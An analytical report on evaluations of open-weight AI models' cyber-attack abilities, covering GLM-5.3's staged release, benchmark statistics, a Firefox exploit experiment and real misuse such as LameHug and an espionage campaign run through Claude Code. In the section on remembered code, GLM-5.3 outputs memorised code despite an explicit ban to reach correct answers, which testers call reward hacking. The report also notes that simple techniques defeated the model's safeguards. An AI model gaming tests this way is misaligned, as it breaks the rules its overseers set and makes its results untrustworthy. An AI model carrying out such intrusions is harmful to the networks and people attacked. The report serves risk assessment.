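AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to measure how far open models lagged behind closed ones. It matched each one with the closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases.

Most of the evidence came from 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, breaking weak encryption or working out what a compiled program does. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need:

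| Level | Typical experience in cybersecurity | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. Both models still matched the same earlier models when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

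AISI also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack consists of 32 steps that build on one another. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model starts with access to the network and has ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

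GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been a leading model. AISI regards these comparisons as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks because it has only a few ranges.

The overall estimate of four to seven months combines the results from both kinds of test. AISI had measured six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025.

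The open models were also cheaper at the prices their developers advertised:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100-million-token run on the range | about $85 | about $46 | about $85 | about $1.19 |
| Average short task | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

The costs for short tasks cover only tasks that both models in a pair always solved. The pairs were Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These costs exclude failed attempts, which would raise the cost per success for a less reliable model. Someone who rents hardware to run the weights privately would also pay a different price.

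Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reached a similar view through its own tests. The model showed strong technical skill and solved three short tasks that required several steps of exploitation. It solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios, although it often completed the early stages. Irregular concludes that GLM-5.2's techniques are about as sophisticated as those of Opus 4.6, and that its main weakness is sustaining a long attack. AISI was more cautious, because its range couldn't show whether GLM-5.2 had stalled from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long plan. The distinction matters for open weights because better agent software could help a model keep track of its plan long after release.

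### Turning months into a difference in ability

CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, using a statistical method that places models and tasks on one scale, much like chess ratings:

odds of success = 10^((model's rating − task's difficulty) ÷ 400)

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its rating, and about a 91 percent chance (odds of ten to one) if its rating is 400 points higher. CAISI finds the ratings and difficulties that best fit the results of many models on several benchmarks, including Cybench and CVE-Bench, which it describes in its 2025 report on DeepSeek. A single rating is convenient for comparing release dates, but it hides differences like the one Irregular found between short tasks and long attacks.

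A lag in months also says little about ability unless one knows how fast closed models are improving. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI calculated in February that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the leading closed models could handle tasks this many times as long as an open model's:

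- 4 months behind: 2^(4 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.8
- 7 months behind: 2^(7 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.8

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved much faster than the February trend, so the same lag now means a larger difference in ability.

The measured lag also describes only past progress. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before Mythos Preview, and AISI says this doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Until one does, open models fall another month behind that jump every month, even if each new one matches some closed model from the recent past.

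### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, made Kimi K3 available on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had only a short time to test it before the release became irreversible. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23 and updated it in August. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

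Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but was far behind the newest American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4 | 32.2 | 76.2 |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

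The figures for the US models are averages, and the institutes again tested these models without their system-level safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the network.

In one of its ten runs on The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps. The other nine runs therefore averaged about 15 steps:

(10 × 17 − 32) ÷ 9 ≈ 15.3

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Four publicly available closed-weight models had already completed the cyber range, and the best did so in six or seven of ten runs.

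One success in ten runs shows that Kimi K3 can carry out the attack, but gives only a rough estimate of its reliability. The 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the rate were 10 percent and the runs were independent, an attacker would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 90 percent chance in 22. At GLM-5.2's price of $46 per run, 22 tries would cost about $1,000. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the owner.

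The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's comparatively weak hacking results may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so its models' answers would contain few examples of exploit work. The test results are consistent with this explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had done little training on exploits.

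TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence. Companies and attackers can now run the model, which has completed The Last Ones, on their own computers.

### Why the same model gets different scores

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24.4 in the joint assessment of Kimi K3. CAISI gave a standard error of 0.9 for the lower score. If the other score was equally uncertain and the errors were independent, chance would produce a gap of at least 3 points about one time in 50. A change in the software or settings is more likely, but UK AISI and CAISI don't explain the difference.

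Lee and Brumley show how much such details can affect results. In one version of their test, models received automatic messages to submit partial work or keep going. With these messages, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical errors. On one flaw, GPT-5.5 ran its own code only when it used OpenAI's agent software. CAISI kept the automatic messages on, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Lee and Brumley's main results.

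Chance affects results more when there are only ten runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, while the later results that Help Net Security reported show three of ten. A difference of one success is not evidence that the model or the test had changed.

Comparisons between models are safest within one report. Subtracting GLM-5.2's earlier score of 21.4 from Kimi K3's 32.2 gives an improvement of 10.8 points, but the joint assessment measured 7.8.

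Estimates of the lag also vary with the benchmarks used. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3, released in August, was about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry estimated six to seven months for the same model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

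Scores can also rise because a model was trained on the answers. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so training data may include discussions of them. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvement among the strongest models. OpenAI was concerned about contamination and built another version with 20 more recent flaws. Astra still ran its own code on these much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra evidently did not rely only on memorized answers, but a new open model's high score on the original 41 flaws would need the same kind of check.

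### What tests without defenders can show

The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a route through the network. A real intruder may find no such route, or may lose access as soon as someone notices strange activity.

These omissions make a success harder to interpret than a failure. If a model can't get through an undefended network, it probably can't take over a well-defended one by itself, at least with the same software and budget. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 was therefore mildly reassuring in July 2026. Kimi K3's one success shows that it can link 32 steps together, but not whether it could stay hidden while doing so.

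Some researchers have added a defender to their tests. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent took over both simulated networks when nothing opposed it. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, from the security company Alias Robotics, reports that in the company's own tests, attackers' success fell to between 0 and 55 percent, depending on the setup, when an automated defender closed off connections and changed the network's rules during the attack. Alias Robotics promotes its own software for such defence, so these figures need independent confirmation. Still, the wide range suggests that a model's score without defenders is a poor guide to its chances against them.

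AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with automatic protection on its machines and no planted attack route. Running without their safeguards, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. A misconfigured router gave the models an unintended advantage by letting them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Zero Energy still had no people or AI system responding to the attack.

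Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But many companies don't have one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

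Assuming a lag of four to six months, Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. This forecast also assumes that open models will catch up after a sudden jump as quickly as they did after smaller improvements, but AISI's July measurements couldn't establish that they will.

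## GLM-5.3: a release delayed two weeks for safety testing

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was an early sign of how quickly open models could catch up. The company announced it on August 14, 2026, two months after publishing GLM-5.2, and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to complete security tests and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons.

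### From announcement to release

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training and writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The company apparently hadn't expected the model to become so much better at turning those flaws into exploits.

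Z.ai said it had added screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. It reserved the most sensitive security functions for verified users, beginning with selected partners. Baptista and Chen compare this to Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos models. The restriction probably didn't cover the whole model, since the DeepLearning.AI article lists ordinary subscriptions from $18 a month.

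Z.ai released the weights on August 25, 11 days after the announcement, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze. Z.ai also published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 321 billion parameters, compared with the full model's 753 billion. By September 2, the full model had about 94,000 downloads and Flash about 441,000.

### CyberGym and Z.ai's own scores

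Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had narrowly beaten Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. CyberGym contains 1,507 real bugs from 188 open-source projects. For each bug, the model has to produce an input that triggers it, and an automatic checker looks for the resulting memory error. noze's earlier article, also titled *GLM-5.3* (2026), stresses that the bugs are already known. The model doesn't have to discover a new vulnerability or take control of anything.

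| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym, bugs triggered | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, exploits built in "2 hours", of 869 | 29 | 36 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, exploits built in "6 hours", of 869 | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 leads Mythos 5 on CyberGym by 0.7 percentage points, or about 10 bugs. If the two results were independent, the formula used for the RAND trial would give an interval of roughly −2 to 3 points for the difference, so the two models are effectively tied. CyberGym also does little to separate these models. GLM-5.2 scored only 7 points below GLM-5.3 on it, but less than half as high on ExploitBench. The claim that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos 5 is therefore fair for triggering known bugs, but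 not for building exploits.

CyberGym scores also depend on how much information the model receives. The benchmark has four levels of information, and in its designers' tests GPT-4.1 triggered 3.45 percent of the bugs at the lowest level and 17.12 percent at the highest. In its notes on its test, Z.ai doesn't state which level it used. GLM-5.3 wasn't on the designers' public leaderboard on August 18. A listing there would have allowed a cleaner comparison with other models.

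Most crashes also don't lead to a new vulnerability. In a search for new flaws, CyberGym collected 759 crashes in programs with the original bug already fixed. Manual checks confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, about one for every 84 crashes.

ExploitGym comes closer to measuring attacks because its 869 tasks require working exploits for flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel. GLM-5.3 built 105 exploits under Z.ai's two-hour limit, compared with five for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 on a set of the same size.

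The time limits aren't clock time, however. Z.ai calculated them from published speeds, using 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. If it divided each model's output by its speed, GLM-5.3 could write nearly three times as much as Kimi K3 within the same limit:

- GLM-5.3 in 2 hours: 115 × 7,200 = 828,000 tokens
- Kimi K3 in 6 hours: 40 × 21,600 = 864,000 tokens

With about the same amount of text, the lead would then be 105 exploits to 70, much smaller than 105 to 36. noze instead interprets the method as already giving the models equal token budgets. If that is right, the lead remains 105 to 36.

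It's also unclear which Anthropic model Z.ai used for comparison. Baptista and Chen call it Mythos 5, which is Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, but the model card labels the column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". A score of 78 percent would be surprising for a model with filters that block exploit work, so Mythos 5 seems more likely.

### What changed during the delay

Z.ai has published little evidence of what it did during the 11 days. The DeepLearning.AI article describes the plan as safety evaluation with vetted security partners, but the model card contains no refusal rates, no findings from those partners and no comparison of the safeguards before and after the delay. It also does not list any test results that would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private. The cyber scores match those in the August 14 announcement, so there is no sign that Z.ai reduced the model's hacking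 ability, although Z.ai may not have repeated the tests.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model. GLM-5.3's licence is nearly as permissive, but companies that sell access to the model and have annual revenue above $10 billion, including affiliates, must pass a security review before using it commercially. Z.ai decides the scope of the review.

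The licence's extra condition could lead the largest cloud companies to monitor how customers use GLM-5.3. But it doesn't apply to smaller hosting companies or to people who run the weights themselves, and criminals would ignore a licence anyway. Flash, the more popular download, has an MIT licence without the condition.

Most of the announced safeguards also work only when Z.ai runs the model, so the downloaded version has only its training to refuse harmful requests. Outside testers found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release.

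### CAISI's and Anthropic's tests

CAISI published its assessment on September 17, 23 days after the weights came out. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and estimated it was about four months behind the leading American models. Kumari (2026) points out in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the comparison included American models available only to vetted users. The practical gap could be smaller for someone without that access.

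Anthropic published its own test results on September 29 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself and significantly increases what malicious actors can do. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments see open weights as dangerous. But it had little commercial reason to report that a free model performed almost as well as one of its own. Anthropic said its findings on capability broadly matched CAISI's.

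On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410. These are success rates of 12.2 and 13.7 percent. If all the attempts were independent:

standard error = √[(0.122 × 0.878)/410 + (0.137 × 0.863)/410] ≈ 0.023

95% interval = 0.015 ± 1.96 × 0.023 ≈ −0.03 to 0.06

Mythos Preview's true score could therefore be anywhere from 3 percentage points behind to 6 points ahead. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one more than half the time, so the difference isn't statistically significant.

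The attempts almost certainly weren't independent, though. ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, so 410 attempts would mean ten at each if Anthropic divided them evenly. A model that exploits a flaw once will probably manage it again, and one that has failed nine times will probably fail the tenth. Repeated attempts therefore provide less information than the same number of attempts at different flaws. Statisticians often adjust for this with an effective sample size:

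effective attempts = total attempts ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of attempts per flaw, and ρ measures how alike those attempts are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if every attempt at a flaw has the same result. The sources don't give ρ, but a few possible values show how much it matters:

| ρ | Effective attempts per model | Approximate 95% interval for Mythos Preview's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
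| 0 | 410 | −3 to 6 points |
| 0.5 | 75 | −9 to 12 points |
| 1 | 41 | −13 to 16 points |

This adjustment goes too far in one respect, because it treats the two models' results as unrelated. Both models attempted the same flaws, and a flaw that was hard for one was probably hard for the other. Comparing the models flaw by flaw would remove some of that shared variation and narrow the interval, but that requires each model's results on each flaw, not just the two totals. Either way, the results give no good evidence that Mythos Preview was better, but they don't prove that the models were equally good.

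The totals also don't show how many different flaws GLM-5.3 exploited. It could have reached 50 successes by exploiting five flaws on all ten attempts or 25 flaws on two attempts each. An attacker who can retry in private would get five usable exploits in the first case and 25 in the second.

The near-tie is still a large change from July, when Kimi K3 hadn't built a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so an open-weight model made the same jump on this benchmark within about five months, which fits CAISI's estimate fairly well. Marginal risk is also a poor defence of this release, because no model that people could already download was known to be as good at building exploits.

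GLM-5.3 also did better on Anthropic's internal benchmark, where it took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. A model with a true success rate of 4 percent would have less than a 2 percent chance of failing all 100 tasks, so this is probably a real improvement, though a small one.

Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown vulnerabilities. In a day-long session that needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention, the model found several flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another test, Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours. The work took 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

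Both sessions show how little time a specialist may need, but they don't measure uplift because Anthropic had no comparison group working without the model. A novice might not have known which target to choose or how to judge the model's progress.

### Irregular's attack scenarios

An exploit is only one part of an attack. Irregular tested the published version of GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that each required several dependent steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once and refused none. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In the completed scenarios, GLM-5.3 moved between machines on a simulated network, repaired its tools when they failed and extracted the target data.

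Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains how the company builds these tests. Its researchers study a real incident and map the attacker's choices, including which steps depend on others. They then design a new network based on that map. The benchmark's environments include simulated employees, some easier to fool than others, and defensive software that responds to the attacker.

These features make a success more informative than one on The Last Ones, where nothing resists the attack. Irregular acknowledges that its simulations can't fully reproduce real defences and human behaviour. It also hasn't fully tested what several models could do together.

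Thirteen scenarios is a small sample, and GLM-5.3 may have failed most of its attempts at the three it completed "at least once." The closed models still did clearly better. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12. If Astra's scenarios were as hard as GLM-5.3's, a gap as large as 9 of 10 against 3 of 13 would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But the two sets weren't identical, so easier scenarios could explain part of the gap.

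### Remembered code

Irregular keeps its scenarios private because a model may already have seen a public test and its answers. Its work on GLM-5.3 also showed that what a model remembers can affect its test results even when the exact problem is new.

To test bug-finding, Irregular added vulnerabilities to open-source code. An AI-assisted review of the transcripts found that GLM-5.3 had often reconstructed the original code from memory, and that this contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined.

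If a tester deletes a safety check from a well-known program, a model that has memorized the original may find the flaw by recalling the missing line, without working out why the check matters. Memorization is much less help to an attacker looking for an unknown flaw in the original program, because the memorized version contains that flaw too. A high score on the altered program can therefore overstate how well the model would find new vulnerabilities.

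In some runs, the remembered code gave the model an early clue, but in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. The 80 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that four-fifths of the successes were false. If memory contributed to 80 of 100 successes, the model might have succeeded anywhere from 20 to 100 times without it.

Cutting off internet access doesn't solve the problem, since the code is already stored in the model's weights. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited GLM-5.3 from outputting code from memory, but the model still repeatedly reproduced such code word for word. It used that code to reach correct answers, so a tester who checked only the final answer would miss the violation. Irregular calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model gets the expected result by breaking a rule the test depends on.

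The same weakness could affect Z.ai's published scores. CyberGym's bugs became public between 2017 and 2025, so a model may have been trained on the corrected code. Z.ai removed the projects' version histories and restricted network access to prevent cheating, but these measures don't stop a model from reproducing fixes it learned in training.

Memory probably doesn't explain most of the improvement over GLM-5.2, though. The two models share a base model, so anything GLM-5.3 memorised in pre-training was also available to GLM-5.2. Later training could have added some answers, but not the answers to Irregular's private scenarios or the unknown browser flaws in Anthropic's experiment. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so memory may inflate the scores of GLM-5.3's competitors too.

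### What a staged release can achieve

Z.ai argued that it should publish such a capable model because defenders need it. It said open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools, and that a few closed providers shouldn't control them. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote on X. It started a programme called Open Source Shield to audit selected projects and give their maintainers access to its models. One example of an open model helping defenders is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after closed models had blocked its investigation. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

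Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, another competitor, responded on August 17 that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The DeepLearning.AI article suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 had failed to build a complete exploit in government tests. Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 have since weakened that argument.

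A delay can partly reconcile the two positions if defenders use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers get it. Z.ai had a public register of flaws that it said its models had found. On August 18 the register listed 2,436, including 1,097 rated critical or high. noze notes that outside security groups had submitted many of them, so the total doesn't measure what the model could do alone.

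Only 53 of the 2,436 flaws were public at that point. Z.ai was withholding the details of the other 2,383, which is normal while maintainers prepare fixes. Some may already have been fixed, but a week later anyone could download GLM-5.3 and search the same programs. Even a finished fix protects only the people who install it. A head start of 11 days was therefore probably too short for most of these flaws.

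The other purpose of a delay is to find problems while the developer can still decide not to publish. This works only if a bad result can change the decision. Z.ai announced the approximate release date along with the tests, published no criteria for passing them, and released the weights three days early. It may have had good results that it kept private, but outsiders cannot check.

All three outside assessments came too late to affect the release. CAISI's came 23 days after the weights were released and Anthropic's 35 days after, while Pogorelec reported Irregular's more than two months after. The British and American institutes had published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 before its planned release, so some independent testing is possible during a short delay. Z.ai's delay would have been more useful if the company had given such testers access, particularly if it had agreed in advance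 to wait for their results.

Even if Z.ai had received the test results earlier, it would have had few good ways to make the published model safer, because attackers could remove any extra refusal training. A more lasting option was to leave security tasks out of post-training, which produced all of GLM-5.3's gains. Z.ai could in principle have published a version trained this way and kept the stronger one on its own service. The published version would probably still have gained some hacking skill from better general coding, and defenders would have lost part of the benefit that Z.ai promised them. Z.ai would also have had to make this choice during training, before the two-week delay began.

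## From test scores to real attacks: the Firefox experiment and recorded misuse

By the end of September 2026, outside tests had shown that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits. But an exploit does harm only when someone uses it against a victim, and none of those tests measured how often that would happen. An experiment on current versions of Firefox came closer to real conditions, and investigators have documented a few real attacks involving a language model.

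### What test scores leave out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda raised this problem in 2025. Risk analysts normally identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies the hazard but only partly shows how often it will occur, because it measures what a model can help with and how reliably, but not how many attackers will bother to use the model.

According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, that depends on whether the model makes an attack cheaper, whether it lets attackers reach many more victims at once, whether people with little skill can use it, and whether the attack still gets past existing defences. The damage then depends on who adopts the model, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and how many new attackers it brings in.

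AI-written phishing emails seem to meet all four conditions, yet the expected rise in phishing didn't appear. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a nonprofit that counts such attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop. It attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, which had given away free web addresses. If so, phishers lacked web addresses rather than well-written emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's emails are would measure the wrong skill.

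Lukošiūtė and Swanda also point to a decade of research on adversarial examples, images altered so that a computer misidentifies them. The paper that started this work in 2013 has more than 18,000 citations. Even so, they found a striking lack of documented cases of attackers using adversarial examples to harm a system in real use.

This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as an estimate of risk. It is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to publish weights, because nobody can observe how attackers use a model before its release. Slow adoption is also less reassuring for an open-weight model, which remains available however long attackers take to adopt it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own test also had gaps, since none of its 100 questions dealt with getting into a network or moving between the machines on it.

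### Six Firefox releases

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested GLM-5.3 on software people were using at the time. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read a security fix and work out what it repairs before users receive it. The delay between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap.

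To imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public on the day each Firefox version was released, and up to 48 hours to find an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each time, it built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without any clicks from the visitor. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version.

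The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment for the model, or more than $16,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker would also have to pay for some of this preparation, but could reuse it on every later version.

The six successes also weren't independent. The attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw from a published fix with the same undisclosed second vulnerability. Ament and colleagues reported that vulnerability to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. Someone who started the next day would have needed another way past the same protections, so the experiment can't show how often GLM-5.3 would succeed after that fix.

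No provider's safeguards interfered, including Z.ai's. The researchers described the task as a security exercise but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. Even if GLM-5.3 had refused, an attacker could probably have got around the refusal. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A malicious-code benchmark would therefore have given little warning of the Firefox result. ExploitBench was a better guide because its tasks, like the Firefox experiment, begin with a published fix.

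ExploitBench did not predict how GLM-5.3 would perform against Chrome, however. On that benchmark, the model had built complete exploits for V8, which is only one component of Chrome, but it failed to compromise the current browser after Ament and colleagues had spent about $100,000 on computing. The researchers don't consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter *AI #190* that a group using ChatGPT, a closed model, had already built a full attack on Chrome and claimed a $250,000 bounty for it.

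Closed models could already exploit the patch gap before GLM-5.3 existed. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It did the same for 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. These rates aren't comparable with Epoch AI's six out of six, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and Epoch AI counted browser versions. GLM-5.3 made this kind of work possible for people who couldn't get access to Mythos Preview.

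### From an exploit to a victim

The Firefox experiment ended once the page had sent the file. A criminal would also have to put the page online and get people to open it while they were still using a vulnerable version. Firefox now updates every week. If the attacker began on release day and finished the exploit in 12 to 48 hours, and the next version contained the fix, it would work on fully updated browsers for another five to six and a half days. It would work for longer against people who put off updating.

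During that time, the attacker would have to keep Mozilla and security companies from noticing the page. The attacker would also need to know which files to take and how to profit from them. Stolen login data might open some of a victim's accounts, but someone would still have to use them to take money or information. GLM-5.3 could help with some of this work, but it had completed only three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios.

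None of these steps is new to criminals, though. Phishing gangs already set up fraudulent pages, attract visitors and sell stolen logins. Anthropic lists finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection as separate work, but says exploit development was the step most limited by scarce expertise. A cheap exploit is therefore probably worth more to an established gang than to a beginner, who would still have to learn the other steps. Ament and colleagues didn't test either group, and they make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

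### LameHug: malware that called an open model

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found malware that queried a language model while it was running. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) describes it as the first known malware to do this. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that the attackers used a hijacked email account to send it to government officials in a file disguised as a ministry document. Other copies looked like AI image generators.

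Once someone opened the file, LameHug sent descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model replied with one-line Windows commands, which LameHug ran to gather information about the computer and copy documents from certain folders. LameHug then sent the results to the attackers.

The evidence that LameHug used Qwen is unusually good, because investigators could read the model's name and the task descriptions in the malware. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, quotes CERT-UA as saying that the descriptions were fixed text. The evidence about who was responsible is weaker, as CERT-UA linked the campaign to APT28, a Russian hacking group, with only moderate confidence.

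Qwen's contribution was small. The attackers had already spelled out what each command should do, and anyone able to write the rest of LameHug could probably have written the commands too. Having a model write them might have helped the malware avoid security software that looks for familiar text, but it also made LameHug depend on an outside service that could have cut it off. OffSeq's *Analyzing LAMEHUG* describes the attack as probably a proof of concept (a trial of the idea).

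LameHug, a real attack, used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen. The attackers reached the model through a service run by Hugging Face instead of running it on their own computers. Hugging Face could in principle have monitored or blocked the requests, but Alibaba couldn't.

A malicious-code benchmark would probably not have revealed this risk, because administrators ask for the same commands every day. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's neutrally worded questions are more relevant. Of these, 17 were about finding out what is on a system and 17 were about collecting data, and the models they tested answered nearly all the neutral questions. But almost any capable coding model would have given similar results, so Alibaba would have had no particular reason to withhold Qwen.

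### GTG-1002: an espionage campaign run through Claude

Two months later, a closed model played a much larger part in an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

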